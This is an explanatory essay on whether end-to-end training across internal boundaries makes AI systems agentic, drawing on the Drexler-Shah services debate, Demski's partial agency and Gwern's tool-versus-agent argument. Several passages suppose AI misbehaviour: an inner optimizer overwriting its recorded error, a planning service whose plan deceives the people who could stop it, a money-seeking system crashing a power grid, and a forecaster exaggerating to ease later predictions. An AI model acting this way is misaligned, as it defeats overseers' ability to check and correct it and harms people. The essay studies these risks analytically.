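# Does Removing Internal Boundaries Make Trained AI Systems Agentic?

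## Internal boundaries, end-to-end training and agency

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems consist of components, each with its own job. A self-driving car may have one component that recognizes objects in camera images and another that steers. Each component passes its results to the next in an agreed form, called the interface, such as a list of detected objects, a piece of text or a row of numbers. An internal boundary is a handover between components that restricts the flow of information, training signal or both. Developers can train the components one at a time or train the whole system on its final result.

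According to one argument in AI safety, training a whole system end to end improves performance because it optimizes across internal boundaries, but the same optimization turns the system into a single agent with a single goal. If so, anyone who keeps the boundaries for safety, for instance so that people can inspect what passes through them, gets worse performance. The AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Eric Drexler have debated a version of this argument.

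### Training a car in parts or as a whole

*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) reports that Stanley, the driverless car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, ran on about thirty software modules. Two components are enough to show how training works. A perception component turns a camera image into a list of objects, each with a three-dimensional box around it. A steering component turns that list into a steering command.

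Suppose both are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training runs an example through the network, measures the error against the desired output and computes the gradient. For each parameter, the gradient gives how much the error would change if that parameter increased slightly. Each parameter is then adjusted by a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and the process repeats.

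In separate training, engineers train the perception component on images with correct boxes around the objects, reducing the errors in the boxes it produces. They train the steering component on lists of objects paired with what a human driver did. Neither component's error depends on the other component. Tampuu and colleagues point out that a perception component that maximizes its average precision treats all objects alike, although nearby moving ones matter most for driving.

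In end-to-end training, the image runs through both components and engineers compare only the final command with the human driver's. Call the perception component's output *z*, the steering command *y*, the error *L*, and any one parameter of the perception component *θ*. The chain rule of calculus then gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y} \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial z} \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}$$

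The middle factor is how strongly the steering command responds to a change in the perception output. A misplaced box around a cyclist just ahead can produce a large gradient, while one around a distant parked car produces almost none because it barely changes the command.

Engineers can also cut the chain on purpose with a stop-gradient, which sets this product to zero at a chosen point. Both components still run together, but the steering error no longer adjusts perception. The survey *Training Deep Architectures Without End-to-End Backpropagation* (2021) uses the term "weakly modular" for this kind of training, which runs the forward pass through the entire model but not the backward pass. Joint training is the broader term for several components learning in the same process from a shared final result, whether or not an interface remains between them.

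Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA trained one network to steer a car without an intermediate list of objects. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) describes the network, which had about 250,000 parameters and turned the pixels of a single front camera into a steering command. It was trained on less than a hundred hours of human driving. Its early layers learned to respond to road edges, although nobody had labelled them. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. The team had designed the last layers as a controller, but noted that end-to-end training leaves no clean break between the part that extracts features and the part that steers.

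Papers on self-driving cars often use "end-to-end" more loosely. Tampuu and colleagues apply it to any car in which a neural network makes the main driving decisions, regardless of how many stages the network was trained in. The argument about agency depends on the narrower meaning, in which training uses the final error to adjust every component.

End-to-end training aims every learning step at the final goal. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) counts this as a merit but notes that, as a result, nothing makes a given module learn the role its designer intended. When Glasmachers chained small, easy-to-train modules and trained them together, each extra module raised the training effort roughly tenfold. That figure probably does not apply to today's deep networks, which have shortcut connections that help gradients pass through and that his modules lacked. The result is still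 a reason not to assume that joint training is always better.

Imitating a driver is a convenient case, because every image comes with a right answer. Often there is only a score, and it may come late. In reinforcement learning a system acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to raise their expected sum, the return. Later rewards usually count for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

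where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. This brings in the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which component or step deserves reward or blame for a final result. A bad score at the end of a trip could come from a missed pedestrian in the third minute or a clumsy turn in the ninth. Gradients that run through both components give each parameter its own correction. A shared reward gives every component the same number, and trial and error has to do the rest.

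### What "removing a boundary" can mean

People use "removing internal boundaries" for three changes, each of which can happen without the other two: training signal starts to cross the boundary between components, the channel the components use at run time gets wider, or one shared target replaces their separate ones.

Training signal can cross an internal boundary that still lets little information through at run time. In a self-driving car, engineers can let the steering error flow back into perception while perception still passes the planner only a short list of bounding boxes and still trains on its own box labels. Much current driving research uses something close to this arrangement. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes "modular end-to-end" systems, which keep perception, prediction and planning as recognizable stages and optimize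 them under a shared objective. According to *MOJITO* (2026), a paper on driving models, most existing end-to-end designs still compress what perception finds into a compact summary, so the planner cannot go back to the sensor data.

Later components cannot recover information that a narrow channel leaves out. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a hidden car at night that is visible only as headlight reflections on other objects. A network with access to the image could learn to use the reflections, but a steering component that receives only a list of object locations could not, however well it was trained.

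Developers can also let models pass more information to each other without training them. Language models that work in teams usually send each other text. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang et al., 2026) replaces the text with the sending model's internal vectors, the numbers from which it computes its words. A formula rotates and rescales these vectors so that the receiving model can take them as input, and neither model's parameters change. With four copies of a small model in a chain, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 78.9% with text to 82.4% with vectors. This gain did not come from optimization across the boundary, because the method involves none.

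The shared target remains to be considered. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) describes training teams of simulated agents that earn a common reward and can exchange only a few discrete signals. In one method, RIAL, each agent learns from the team's reward and no gradient passes between agents. A sender is rewarded for a useful message only if the receiver acts on it correctly, so good codes are hard to find by chance. In the other method, DIAL, messages are real numbers during training, and the gradient passes from the receiver back to the sender. After training, the agents use discrete signals. Both methods have a shared target and a narrow channel at run time, but only DIAL passes gradients between agents during training.

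| System | Training signal crosses | Wide channel at run time | One target for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with separately trained components | no | no | no |
| Car whose perception learns from box labels and steering error | yes | no | no |
| StateBridge | no | yes | no |
| RIAL | no | no | yes |
| DIAL | yes | no | yes |
| NVIDIA's single network | yes | yes | yes |

The systems in the top and bottom rows differ in every factor in the table, and in practice they usually differ in network size and training data too. If the single network drives better, this comparison alone cannot show which difference was responsible.

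### Agentic systems and unified ones

Definitions of agency in AI vary widely. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven. The loosest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. By that definition every self-driving car is an agent, however its makers trained it. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, gives a much stricter definition: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". For Foster, an agent is distinctive because it works out a course of action at run time, while an ordinary program follows one that a developer wrote beforehand.

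A workable middle definition is that a system is agentic if it chooses actions over several steps to bring about an outcome and adjusts when circumstances change. Researchers have also proposed formal tests of agency. Unified agency is a stronger property that requires all the components to serve one goal held by the whole system.

A system can be agentic without being unified. Imagine that the two-component car also has a route planner, and that engineers trained each component separately. The car is agentic because it heads for an address and takes another route when it finds a road closed. (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile four systems as agents, including a Waymo robotaxi.) But the perception component's training had nothing to do with the address, so it didn't push the component to report a false obstacle, even if doing so would get the passenger home sooner. The goal is in the planner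 and in the way engineers connected the components.

Language-model agents show the same thing in software. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as a learned model inside a harness, the ordinary program that supplies tools, memory, permissions and stopping rules. Together they can pursue a user's goal through many steps, even though the harness is fixed code with no goal. The paper treats this boundary as independent of how the model was trained, whether by predicting text, by reinforcement learning or by both. But it also notes that when developers reward a model for the outcome of long tasks with tools, the model can learn when to stop or retry, taking over part of the harness's job while the interface between them looks the same.

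End-to-end training does not guarantee agency. NVIDIA's network has no internal boundaries, and all of it was trained on a single error. It turns one image into one steering command, with no destination and no plan. One could object that it is a small network from 2016 that learned by imitation, while the worry concerns large systems that learn from the results of long chains of action. That is fair, but it means the argument depends partly on the length and kind of the training task, not only on the absence of boundaries.

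### The argument as three claims

The performance claim is that whole-system training improves results by optimizing across internal boundaries. Bojarski and colleagues made an early version of this claim, predicting better driving because "internal components self-optimize to maximize overall system performance", but they did not compare their car with a modular one. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a review of driving research, gives the same reason for the field's move to end-to-end models and separately cites the removal of information bottlenecks. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that joint training could let performance rise simply with more training resources. A clean test would hold the channel, the data and the network size fixed and change only whether the gradient crosses the boundary.

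The agency claim is that this same optimization produces one goal-directed agent. End-to-end training does select every component for its contribution to one result. This can change what passes through an interface, because any output that lowers the final error will do, even one that no longer means "there is an object here". But a system trained toward a result need not represent that result or plan for it, so the agency claim needs a further step that the performance claim does not.

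According to the cost claim, keeping boundaries therefore always reduces performance. This is much stronger than the performance claim. Even if past gains came from optimizing across boundaries, a better interface might still recover them. Whether keeping boundaries makes a system safer depends on the agency claim. If a system with boundaries can become a unified agent anyway, giving up performance to keep them improves safety less than it seems to.

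### Measuring the cost

Safety researchers call such a cost an alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines it as the extra cost of building an AI system that is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend, rather than an unaligned one. The cost can be developer time, computation or lost performance.

One measure is the performance gap at equal computation. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) computes it as a language model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. For boundaries, the equivalent gap is the score of the best design without the boundary minus that of the best design with it, given the same amount of computation.

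The other measure is the factor of extra computation needed to close the gap. Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, prefers this kind of measure because it translates into money. If the safer model must always produce two answers and keep the better one to match the other model, it needs twice as much computation at run time. If the boundary changes how a system learns, training computation should be counted too.

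The two measures can give very different impressions of the same system. If doubling the computation adds two points to the score, closing a two-point gap takes twice the computation. If progress has slowed and a doubling adds only half a point, closing the same gap takes four doublings, or sixteen times the computation. And if the interface drops something the task requires, like the headlight reflections, extra computation may never close the gap.

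The tax can also be negative. Leike reports that human raters preferred answers from InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions, to those from a plain GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. A boundary could likewise improve a system, for example by protecting its components from the interference that Glasmachers found.

Measuring a performance loss once does not show that it is unavoidable. To be unavoidable, the loss must persist in the best bounded design anyone can build, since a loss in a careless design may only reflect the carelessness. It also must not shrink with scale. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) reports that a prompt steering models toward helpful, honest and harmless answers slightly reduced performance, with no significant dependence on model size. Closing a constant gap can still take a larger multiple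 of computation as models grow, if each doubling of computation improves performance less.

Finally, the claim that internal boundaries always reduce performance has to hold even when the interface is improved. If a car ignores a ball rolling into the road because "ball" is not on its list of object types, engineers can fix this by extending the list. They could keep extending it until the interface passed everything in the image, but the boundary would then exist in name only. The claim is therefore definite only once someone has said what the boundary is for, such as letting a person read everything that crosses it. The unbounded system should then be compared with a system that uses the best interface that still serves that purpose. If the two performed equally well on even one real task, that would show that boundaries do not always reduce performance.

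## Arguments that link end-to-end training to unified goals

Much of the debate about internal boundaries goes back to a proposal to build general AI out of many limited parts. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to the usual picture of advanced AI as a single machine mind with its own goals, and proposed a collection of services instead. Shah's 2019 summary, published under the same title, defines a service as an AI system that does a limited job with limited time and resources.

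Drexler uses translation as one example. Translating well may take broad knowledge of history and science, but the task is finished once the text is translated, and acquiring money or power would not help. Developing a new service is also a service, so the collection of services could grow until it covered any task people gave it. Drexler argues that such a collection would be generally intelligent without being one agent.

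### Performance on one task and on many

Shah doubted that the collection of services would stay competitive. In his summary, he argued from the record of deep learning that whatever engineers can train end to end will work better than a structured approach. He cited computer vision and language processing, and thought robotics was going the same way. He expected services to come first, because structured approaches need less computation, but integrated systems to overtake them later. In emails to Drexler, which Shah published in part, he stated more precisely that for any particular task, given enough computation, data and model size, an opaque and well-integrated system will outperform a transparent, modular one.

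Shah limited this claim to performance on the task itself. He conceded Drexler's point that a structured system generalizes better to situations unlike its training, which makes it more robust and flexible and helps it transfer skills. A car company cares how its cars drive both on roads that resemble the training data and in their first snowstorm. If Shah is right on both points, the modular car may drive better in the snow, and keeping boundaries does not always reduce performance.

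Shah's evidence came partly from the record of those three fields and partly from analogies with people. Academics who work in two disciplines carry ways of solving problems from one to the other, and people's unspoken understanding of other people is far better than psychology's explicit theories. People do tackle large tasks in a structured way, but Shah attributed that to the limits of human brains. The analogies are suggestive at most, since nobody can vary how well integrated a brain is while holding everything else fixed. The record in vision and language is better evidence, though both fields also gained data and computing power while they were changing methods.

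Drexler argues that people expect too much of integration because a single agent hides its complexity and so looks simpler than a set of separate services. A single system that can drive, translate and design molecules must have some internal way of applying the right skill to each problem. Engineers could presumably use the same mechanism to connect separate services.

Drexler also asks what it would mean to train a general system end to end. The method needs an input, an output and a final error. For NVIDIA's steering network, these were an image, a steering command and the difference between that command and the driver's. A system that is supposed to drive, hold witty conversations and do AI research has no obvious equivalent, and Drexler notes that in 2019 researchers struggled to transfer learning even between similar games. He describes broad ability as consisting of many tasks, each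 with its own relation between input and result.

Training only on the final task can also give a component too little experience. Driving datasets rarely show children running after balls, which is common on playgrounds. A separate model of human behaviour, trained on many settings, could help the car anticipate behaviour that its own training barely covered. In this example the boundary improves performance because it lets several systems share a component that has learned its subject in depth.

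Drexler added in the emails that direct links between fields such as organic synthesis, ancient Greek and traffic planning are probably sparse. If so, optimizing across the boundaries between them would bring little benefit, even if optimizing across the boundary between a car's perception and its steering brings a lot. Shah suspected that the links only look sparse because human minds are limited, but said he did not know how to argue for this. A reader of the exchange suggested training two networks on unrelated tasks, such as playing Mario and translating Greek, then connecting their inner layers and seeing whether training makes the connections strong.

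A collection of services also needs a way to find the right one. Drexler suggests giving every task and every service a position in a shared space, as a list of numbers. With **q** for the task and **k** for a service, a standard measure of closeness is the cosine similarity

$$\cos(\mathbf q,\mathbf k)=\frac{\mathbf q\cdot\mathbf k}{\lVert \mathbf q\rVert\,\lVert \mathbf k\rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two point the same way and near 0 for most unrelated pairs. The system sends the task to the closest service. If none is close, a service that builds services trains a new one or adapts a neighbour. The search itself is cheap: Drexler cites an algorithm that finds a hundred near neighbours among more than ten million positions in milliseconds.

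Drexler would remove boundaries between services wherever that is worthwhile. Services could exchange vectors that no person can read, and engineers could jointly train services that often work together. He still expects many boundaries to remain, while Shah expects few to survive, so their positions are closer than they first appear. Shah also warned that each step toward merging services reduces the safety advantage. The more the services merge, the harder it becomes to work out what a given service can know, or to notice when one is doing harm.

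One of Drexler's own examples supports Shah's warning. In a translation network from 2017, a managing component sent pieces of each sentence to a few out of thousands of small "expert" networks, which developed specialties during training that nobody had designed. Drexler takes this as a sign that even a single task divides naturally into parts. But the example also shows that a division of labour can arise inside a network without giving people an interface they can read.

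Later events supported Shah on one point. Looking back on his report in 2023, Drexler granted that large language models show how one system can have many abilities, which he thought weakened his argument about hidden complexity significantly but not decisively. A single training target, predicting the next word, turned out to cover conversation, translation and programming. Drexler also pointed out that developers adapt these general models to narrow roles with further training and prompts, so broad ability had not ended specialized services.

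### Integration without a long-term goal

After the emails, Shah divided the dispute into two questions: whether advanced systems will be opaque and well integrated or transparent and modular, and whether integrated systems will pursue long-term goals. He and Drexler disagreed on the first, but he was not sure they disagreed much on the second. He thought it reasonable to expect integrated systems that specialize in bounded tasks and do not search widely for long-term plans. He still worried about inner optimizers, which are parts of a trained network that themselves search for ways to reach some goal.

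So Shah defended the performance claim without committing himself to the agency claim. The agency claim comes closer to one conception of AI risk that he described elsewhere in the discussion. In that conception, optimization pressure acts on an integrated system as a whole, much as in end-to-end training, until the entire system is "pointed at" one goal about the long-term course of the world and uses all its intelligence to reach that goal.

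To be agentic, a system must plan how to bring about the final result, and that result must lie far in the future. The pressure from end-to-end training does not supply either condition by itself. A translation network can lack both, because nothing in its training rewards planning beyond the sentence.

Drexler goes further and argues that strong optimization constrains a system. If training rewards only the bounded task, more training should remove computation used for anything else, including schemes for the distant future. Shah's summary compares this to a car built for racing, which makes a poor bus. But Shah thought the argument missed the case that worries people most, a system that keeps learning or planning while it runs. A network with access to external memory might carry out a planning process that its designers never trained as a separate component. Language-model agents with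 memory and tools are much closer to that case than a translator is.

### The computation-graph conjecture

Someone else in the discussion asked why the choice had to be between separate services and one integrated agent. Suppose a language model supplies its internal representation of text to a classifier, a keyboard's autocorrection and a translation system. Each could send its error back to the language model, which would then improve for all of them. Any part of a larger network of services could be trained this way, so there are many options between fully separate and fully end-to-end training.

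This works even where the chain of calculation includes random choices. A stochastic computation graph is a diagram of a calculation in which some steps compute a value from earlier ones and others draw a value at random. A random draw has no slope for a gradient to follow, but trial and error can replace it. If a component with parameters *θ* chooses *x* with probability *p*, and the final loss is *L*, then

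$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[L(x)] = \mathbb E\big[L(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

Estimating the right-hand side requires only sampled choices and the losses that followed. Over many samples, training makes choices with low losses more likely. Components that exchange discrete messages can therefore still learn from one final result, although the estimates are noisy.

From this, the commenter conjectured that if such a graph describes a network of services and engineers train the network end to end, it is equivalent to some agent that maximizes a utility function. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. If the conjecture were true in an interesting sense, it would supply the missing connection between joint training and unified agency. The commenter allowed that the description might not fit services that create further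 services. Shah broadly agreed that there is a range between the extremes, and was mainly concerned that the shared representation would become harder for people to interpret.

As it stands, the conjecture establishes very little, because almost any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), gives a construction that shows this. Take any policy, meaning a rule that fixes what a system does after each possible history *h* of observations and actions. Then define

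$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Over a hundred steps, the policy scores 100 on *U*, the maximum possible, and any system that behaves differently scores less. In this sense, a robot that only twitches also maximizes a utility function, as do an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A", a network of services whose engineers blocked every gradient between components, and an untrained network. Since systems without end-to-end training are also equivalent to some utility maximizer, this property cannot be an effect of that training.

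One reader of Shah's essay replied that real systems cannot be as arbitrary as his examples. A table listing a random action for every possible history would be larger than the universe, so any AI that people can build must follow some simpler pattern. This is true, but a simple pattern need not be a goal, since one line of code is enough to make a system twitch.

A better version of the conjecture would require a simple utility function over states of the world that predicts what the system will do in new situations. Shah himself expects that a system maximizing a utility function it explicitly represents would usually be goal-directed. But someone would still have to show that end-to-end training produces such a system, and the existence of the graph does not show this.

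The training process uses the loss to adjust parameters, and the trained system may never represent it. This weakens the case for treating the loss, with its sign reversed, as the system's utility function, though it is the obvious candidate. Drexler makes this point about reinforcement learning, where the word "reward" can be confusing. Researchers who train one system on several games rescale the rewards from game to game so that learning works, which would be odd if the rewards measured how much the system valued each outcome. Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train parts that nobody would call agents, such as the mechanism that directs a vision network to one region of an image.

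In the language-model example there is not even a single natural loss. The engineers have to add up three errors:

$$L = w_1L_{\text{classifier}} + w_2L_{\text{autocorrect}} + w_3L_{\text{translation}}$$

The developers choose how much weight each product gets, perhaps based on its number of customers. Training the shared model then produces a compromise that may make autocorrection slightly worse and translation better. Every part has adapted to one number, but that doesn't seem to give the three products a shared purpose.

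A system could still acquire a goal that resembles its reward. Drexler himself describes a system with internet access whose training rewards the flow of money into certain accounts. It might profit by betting against a company's shares and then crashing a power grid. The danger in his example comes from giving the system an open-ended task and letting it act anywhere in the world, and it would remain even if the system consisted of several components with readable interfaces.

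Drexler has another argument against treating a collection of services as one agent, and it is a good one when the services have separate targets. He points out that there is no standard way to add up the utilities of several agents, and that users may want services to compete, for instance when one proposes a plan and another criticizes it. Joint training on a shared loss removes the separate targets, so this conjecture has to be answered on other grounds.

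### Partial agency

In *Partial Agency*, Demski (2019) asks why some systems don't optimize everything they could influence. A good weather forecaster, for example, changes the forecast to fit the weather but doesn't try to change the weather to fit the forecast, although either would improve the score. Demski calls a system a partial agent if it optimizes through only some of its channels of influence, and a full agent if it uses them all.

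Suppose a network forecasts traffic on a bridge every hour, and drivers read the forecasts. If the network exaggerates the eight o'clock traffic, many drivers stay away, and the nine o'clock traffic becomes easier to predict. In a hypothetical case, forecasts without exaggeration have an error of 1.0 in each hour, while exaggerating gives errors of 1.2 at eight and 0.4 at nine. Exaggerating therefore lowers the total error from 2.0 to 1.6.

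Supervised learning, in which each example comes with a correct answer, does not reward this. Call the two errors *ℓ*₁ and *ℓ*₂, the first forecast *a*₁ and the second question *q*₂. The full effect of the first forecast on the total error *L* is

$$\frac{dL}{da_1} = \frac{\partial \ell_1}{\partial a_1} + \frac{\partial \ell_2}{\partial q_2}\cdot\frac{\partial q_2}{\partial a_1}$$

Ordinary supervised training leaves out the last term, the effect through the drivers, because it takes each question as given and computes the gradient one example at a time. At eight o'clock, exaggeration only increases the error, so training weakens the parts of the network that produced the exaggeration. At nine, training strengthens the parts that made an accurate forecast, whether or not they helped make that hour easy to forecast.

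Exaggeration could survive for a while if the same parts of the network happen to make both forecasts, but Demski argues that this is fragile. Other parts may be equally good at the easy nine o'clock forecast, and they share the credit for it without having taken the penalty at eight. He compares them to parasites. The parts that exaggerate take the whole penalty and receive only some of the benefit, so over time the parts that don't exaggerate tend to prevail. The effect is the same as putting a stop-gradient between one question and the next.

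Reinforcement learning removes that block because it credits an action with the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. If the reward is the negative of the error, exaggerating earns −1.2 − 0.4γ and honesty earns −1 − γ, so exaggeration has the higher return whenever γ is greater than one third. With a typical discount factor close to 1, training would clearly favour exaggeration, provided the learner tried it often enough to detect the difference.

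That proviso matters because it is hard to assign credit across time. Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) explains why learning to predict is easier than learning to act. A learner can compare a wrong prediction with the correct answer and adjust accordingly. When it acts, it sees only what happened next, and does not know which of its earlier actions was responsible or what reward another action would have brought.

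One way to credit actions for later rewards is to train a second component, called a critic, to predict future reward, and to judge each action by whether the prediction rises or falls. Another is to credit every earlier action with each reward and rely on repetition to average out the mistakes. This requires similar situations to recur, so researchers usually divide experience into episodes, such as single games. Actions then get no credit for rewards after the episode ends, and discounting reduces their credit for distant rewards within it. Even reinforcement learning tends to produce partial agents in this sense.

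Demski had long assumed that agents tend toward full agency, and that this tendency would defeat attempts to engineer partial agency. Here he tentatively proposes the reverse, that learning produces partial agency by default and full agency is hard to train for. He does not claim that every learning method produces partial agents.

Gradients can cross boundaries between components and boundaries between moments in time, and the difference matters for the agency claim. End-to-end training carries the error across the first kind, but not necessarily the second. NVIDIA's network had no internal boundaries, but its training gave no credit for handling one frame in a way that made the next easier. Developers can also reward a system of components with fixed interfaces for what happens an hour later. Demski's argument suggests that credit across time matters more for long-term planning than credit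 across components. Developers can block credit across time, and some training methods do so on purpose.

He excludes inner optimizers from the conclusion. The argument about parasites assumes that many small parts of the network compete for credit. If one coherent part has started to search for good strategies, the others may have too little information to exploit what it does, in which case all the gradients improve that part. Behaviour in training also doesn't establish such a part's goals. It could give short-sighted answers throughout training while its goals extend further, or it could be short-sighted but have a goal quite different from accuracy.

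Wei Dai, a frequent critic in these discussions, also pointed out that a network that ignores later questions could still tamper with the present one, and Demski agreed. A capable inner optimizer whose goal is to lower the recorded error might exploit a flaw in the computer that runs it and overwrite the record while answering a single question. Another commenter thought this unlikely, because training would probably find a simpler goal than one that requires a model of the computer's memory. Dai replied that the simpler goals would do worse given varied enough data and enough training. Demski also leaned toward thinking the tampering unlikely, but wanted any full theory of partial agency to account for it.

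### Connecting a planner to an executor

Wei Dai also doubted that people could avoid building an agent by training components separately, as they could if joint training were the source of agency. Dai asked why someone couldn't connect a component that makes plans to one that carries them out, then give the pair access to the internet. Nobody would need to train the two together, and they could communicate in plain text.

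Shah did not think that this was the unified agent of his picture. No optimization pressure had acted on the pair as a whole, and what it pursued would depend on the request. People could also read the plan before the executor received it, or check it against a model of what humans approve of. But the pair still counts as agentic if the planner revises its plans as results come in. Drexler accepts the general point, writing that combinations of services could implement behaviours "up to and including those of unitary AGI systems". (AGI is artificial general intelligence.)

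In the comments on Shah's summary, Dai imagined asking a planning service for a way to cure cancer. The service is bounded because it stops once it has produced a plan, but the plan might involve deceiving the people who could stop it, or even causing human extinction. Shah replied that the dangerous subgoals would then be "one level up", in the plan rather than the service, and that this seemed easier to deal with, though he could not really explain why. One reason he offered was that a plan people can see is easier to interpret and correct than a goal inside a network.

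That advantage lasts only while people keep the text that crosses the interface readable and check it. Dai expected that someone in a hurry would stop requiring that humans understand the plans and would optimize them for direct use by machines. The boundary and the separate training would remain, but the text would no longer help anyone check the system, so separate training does not prevent agency.

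### Learning from action

A different account puts the source of agency at the boundary between a system and the world. It began as a reply to Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, who had proposed what he called tool AI. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but the tool only displays the answer, as Google Maps displays a route, while the agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought developers could usually separate calculating an action from carrying it out, and leave the latter to people.

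Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs will lose to agents, first because they are slower. If a human takes a fraction *f* of the time for each decision, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*f* times as fast. A trading system that spends half its time waiting for a person can therefore at most double its speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern reports that in chess tournaments where humans could team up with programs, from about 2007 players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake.

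The second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent. A system that chooses its actions can decide which data to collect, how long to think about a problem and when to look something up. In statistics, experiments that shift effort toward whatever is proving hard to estimate can gain 50% or more over designs that divide it equally. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always refrain from acting and behave like a tool.

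The proof applies to the best possible systems, but training still has to find them, and a larger set of possible behaviours gives it more to search. Gwern adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help, and a horizon long enough for exploration to be worthwhile. Elsewhere in the essay, Gwern calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

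Gwern also uses "action" broadly, to include attention, in which a network puts more weight on some parts of its input than on others. Attention has greatly improved performance, but a network that weights the words of a sentence within one calculation is not acting over several steps toward an outcome. Drexler cites the same mechanism as a small-scale version of matching tasks to services. If attention can illustrate both an agent's choices and a well-organized collection of services, it is weak evidence that a system is either one.

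Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, replied that he did not dispute that agents are useful or think that humans must always stay in the loop. In his view, tools and agents specialize more than they compete. He argued that the most efficient known way to turn computation into intelligence is to train a very large model to predict fixed data, which involves no action. He called the result an "intelligence forklift". He put this stage's share of the computation for GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 chatbot model, at 99.9%. A light adapter then made it possible for people to talk to the model.

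Demski's point about credit assignment suggests why training on prediction is so efficient. A predictor learns how to improve from every word of the data, while a system learning to act has to discover how to improve. But Barak's figure is out of date, because developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning on long tasks. Even before that stage, a predictor is not entirely free of agency. Gwern first thought the possibility that a tool might develop its own planning was mostly theoretical, but changed that view after seeing how well GPT-3 could imitate agents when it had learned only to predict text. The people who wrote that text had goals, and predicting what they would write next requires some model of how they pursue them.

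## Mathematical results on training parts separately or together

A small calculation shows how joint training can help. Suppose one component, the sender, observes two independent random quantities, *a* and *b*. Both average zero, but *a* has variance 9 and *b* has variance 1, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The sender can pass on only one number, a weighted sum *m* = *αa* + *βb*. Another component, the receiver, uses *m* to predict *b*. The system's error is the average squared difference between the prediction and *b*.

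Engineers who train the sender separately need a target for it. A natural choice is to minimize the total squared error in reconstructing *a* and *b* from *m* alone. If the sender passes on *a*, the best guess for *b* is zero, and the error is 1. If it passes on *b*, the error is 9, and mixtures give errors in between. So the sender learns to pass on *a*. The receiver then has no information about *b*, so it learns to predict zero every time, and the final error is 1.

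In general, if the receiver multiplies the message by *κ*, the final error is

$$L = 9\kappa^2\alpha^2 + (1-\kappa\beta)^2$$

Joint training can bring this down to 0 by setting *α* to 0 and *κβ* to 1, so that the sender passes on *b*.

But separate training can also reach 0. Suppose the engineers multiply errors in *b* by *w* in the sender's own target. Passing on *a* now gives a loss of *w* and passing on *b* still gives 9, so the sender passes on *b* whenever *w* is above 9. The engineers need to know what matters downstream, but no training signal has to cross the boundary. An interface with room for two numbers would also work. Neither joint nor separate training produces anything like the pursuit of a goal. The sender multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up, and joint training finds better weights.

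A similar result holds in larger systems where a prediction feeds into an optimization. According to *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026), the gradient of the final decision's loss equals the gradient of the ordinary squared prediction error once the parts of that error that don't affect the decision are removed. In practice, those parts can be very hard to identify. The engineers of a self-driving car would have to specify how much an error in each box matters in each scene, while joint training derives this from the final error.

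### The best possible system and the one that training finds

Call the sender's parameters *θ*₁ and the receiver's *θ*₂, and let *θ*₁ˢ be the parameters that the sender gets from separate training. If the interface stays the same, then

$$\min_{\theta_1,\theta_2} L(\theta_1,\theta_2)\;\le\;\min_{\theta_2} L(\theta_1^{s},\theta_2)$$

because the left side searches every combination, including the ones on the right. The best jointly chosen system therefore can't be worse than the best system with a separately trained sender. The two can be equal, as they are in the example when *w* is above 9.

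Like Gwern's proof about agents and tools, this result concerns only the best possible systems. Developers have to look for those systems with a limited sample and a search method that can get stuck before finding them.

The search can get stuck even in the example. Suppose engineers first train the two components separately and then switch to joint training. They start with *α* = 1, *β* = 0 and *κ* = 0, since the receiver has learned to ignore the message. The three derivatives of *L* are

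$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha}=18\kappa^2\alpha,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta}=-2\kappa(1-\kappa\beta),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \kappa}=18\kappa\alpha^2-2\beta(1-\kappa\beta)$$

and all of them are zero at this point. Gradient descent doesn't move, although an error of 0 is available. The sender has no reason to send *b* while the receiver ignores it, and the receiver has no reason to listen while the sender sends *a*.

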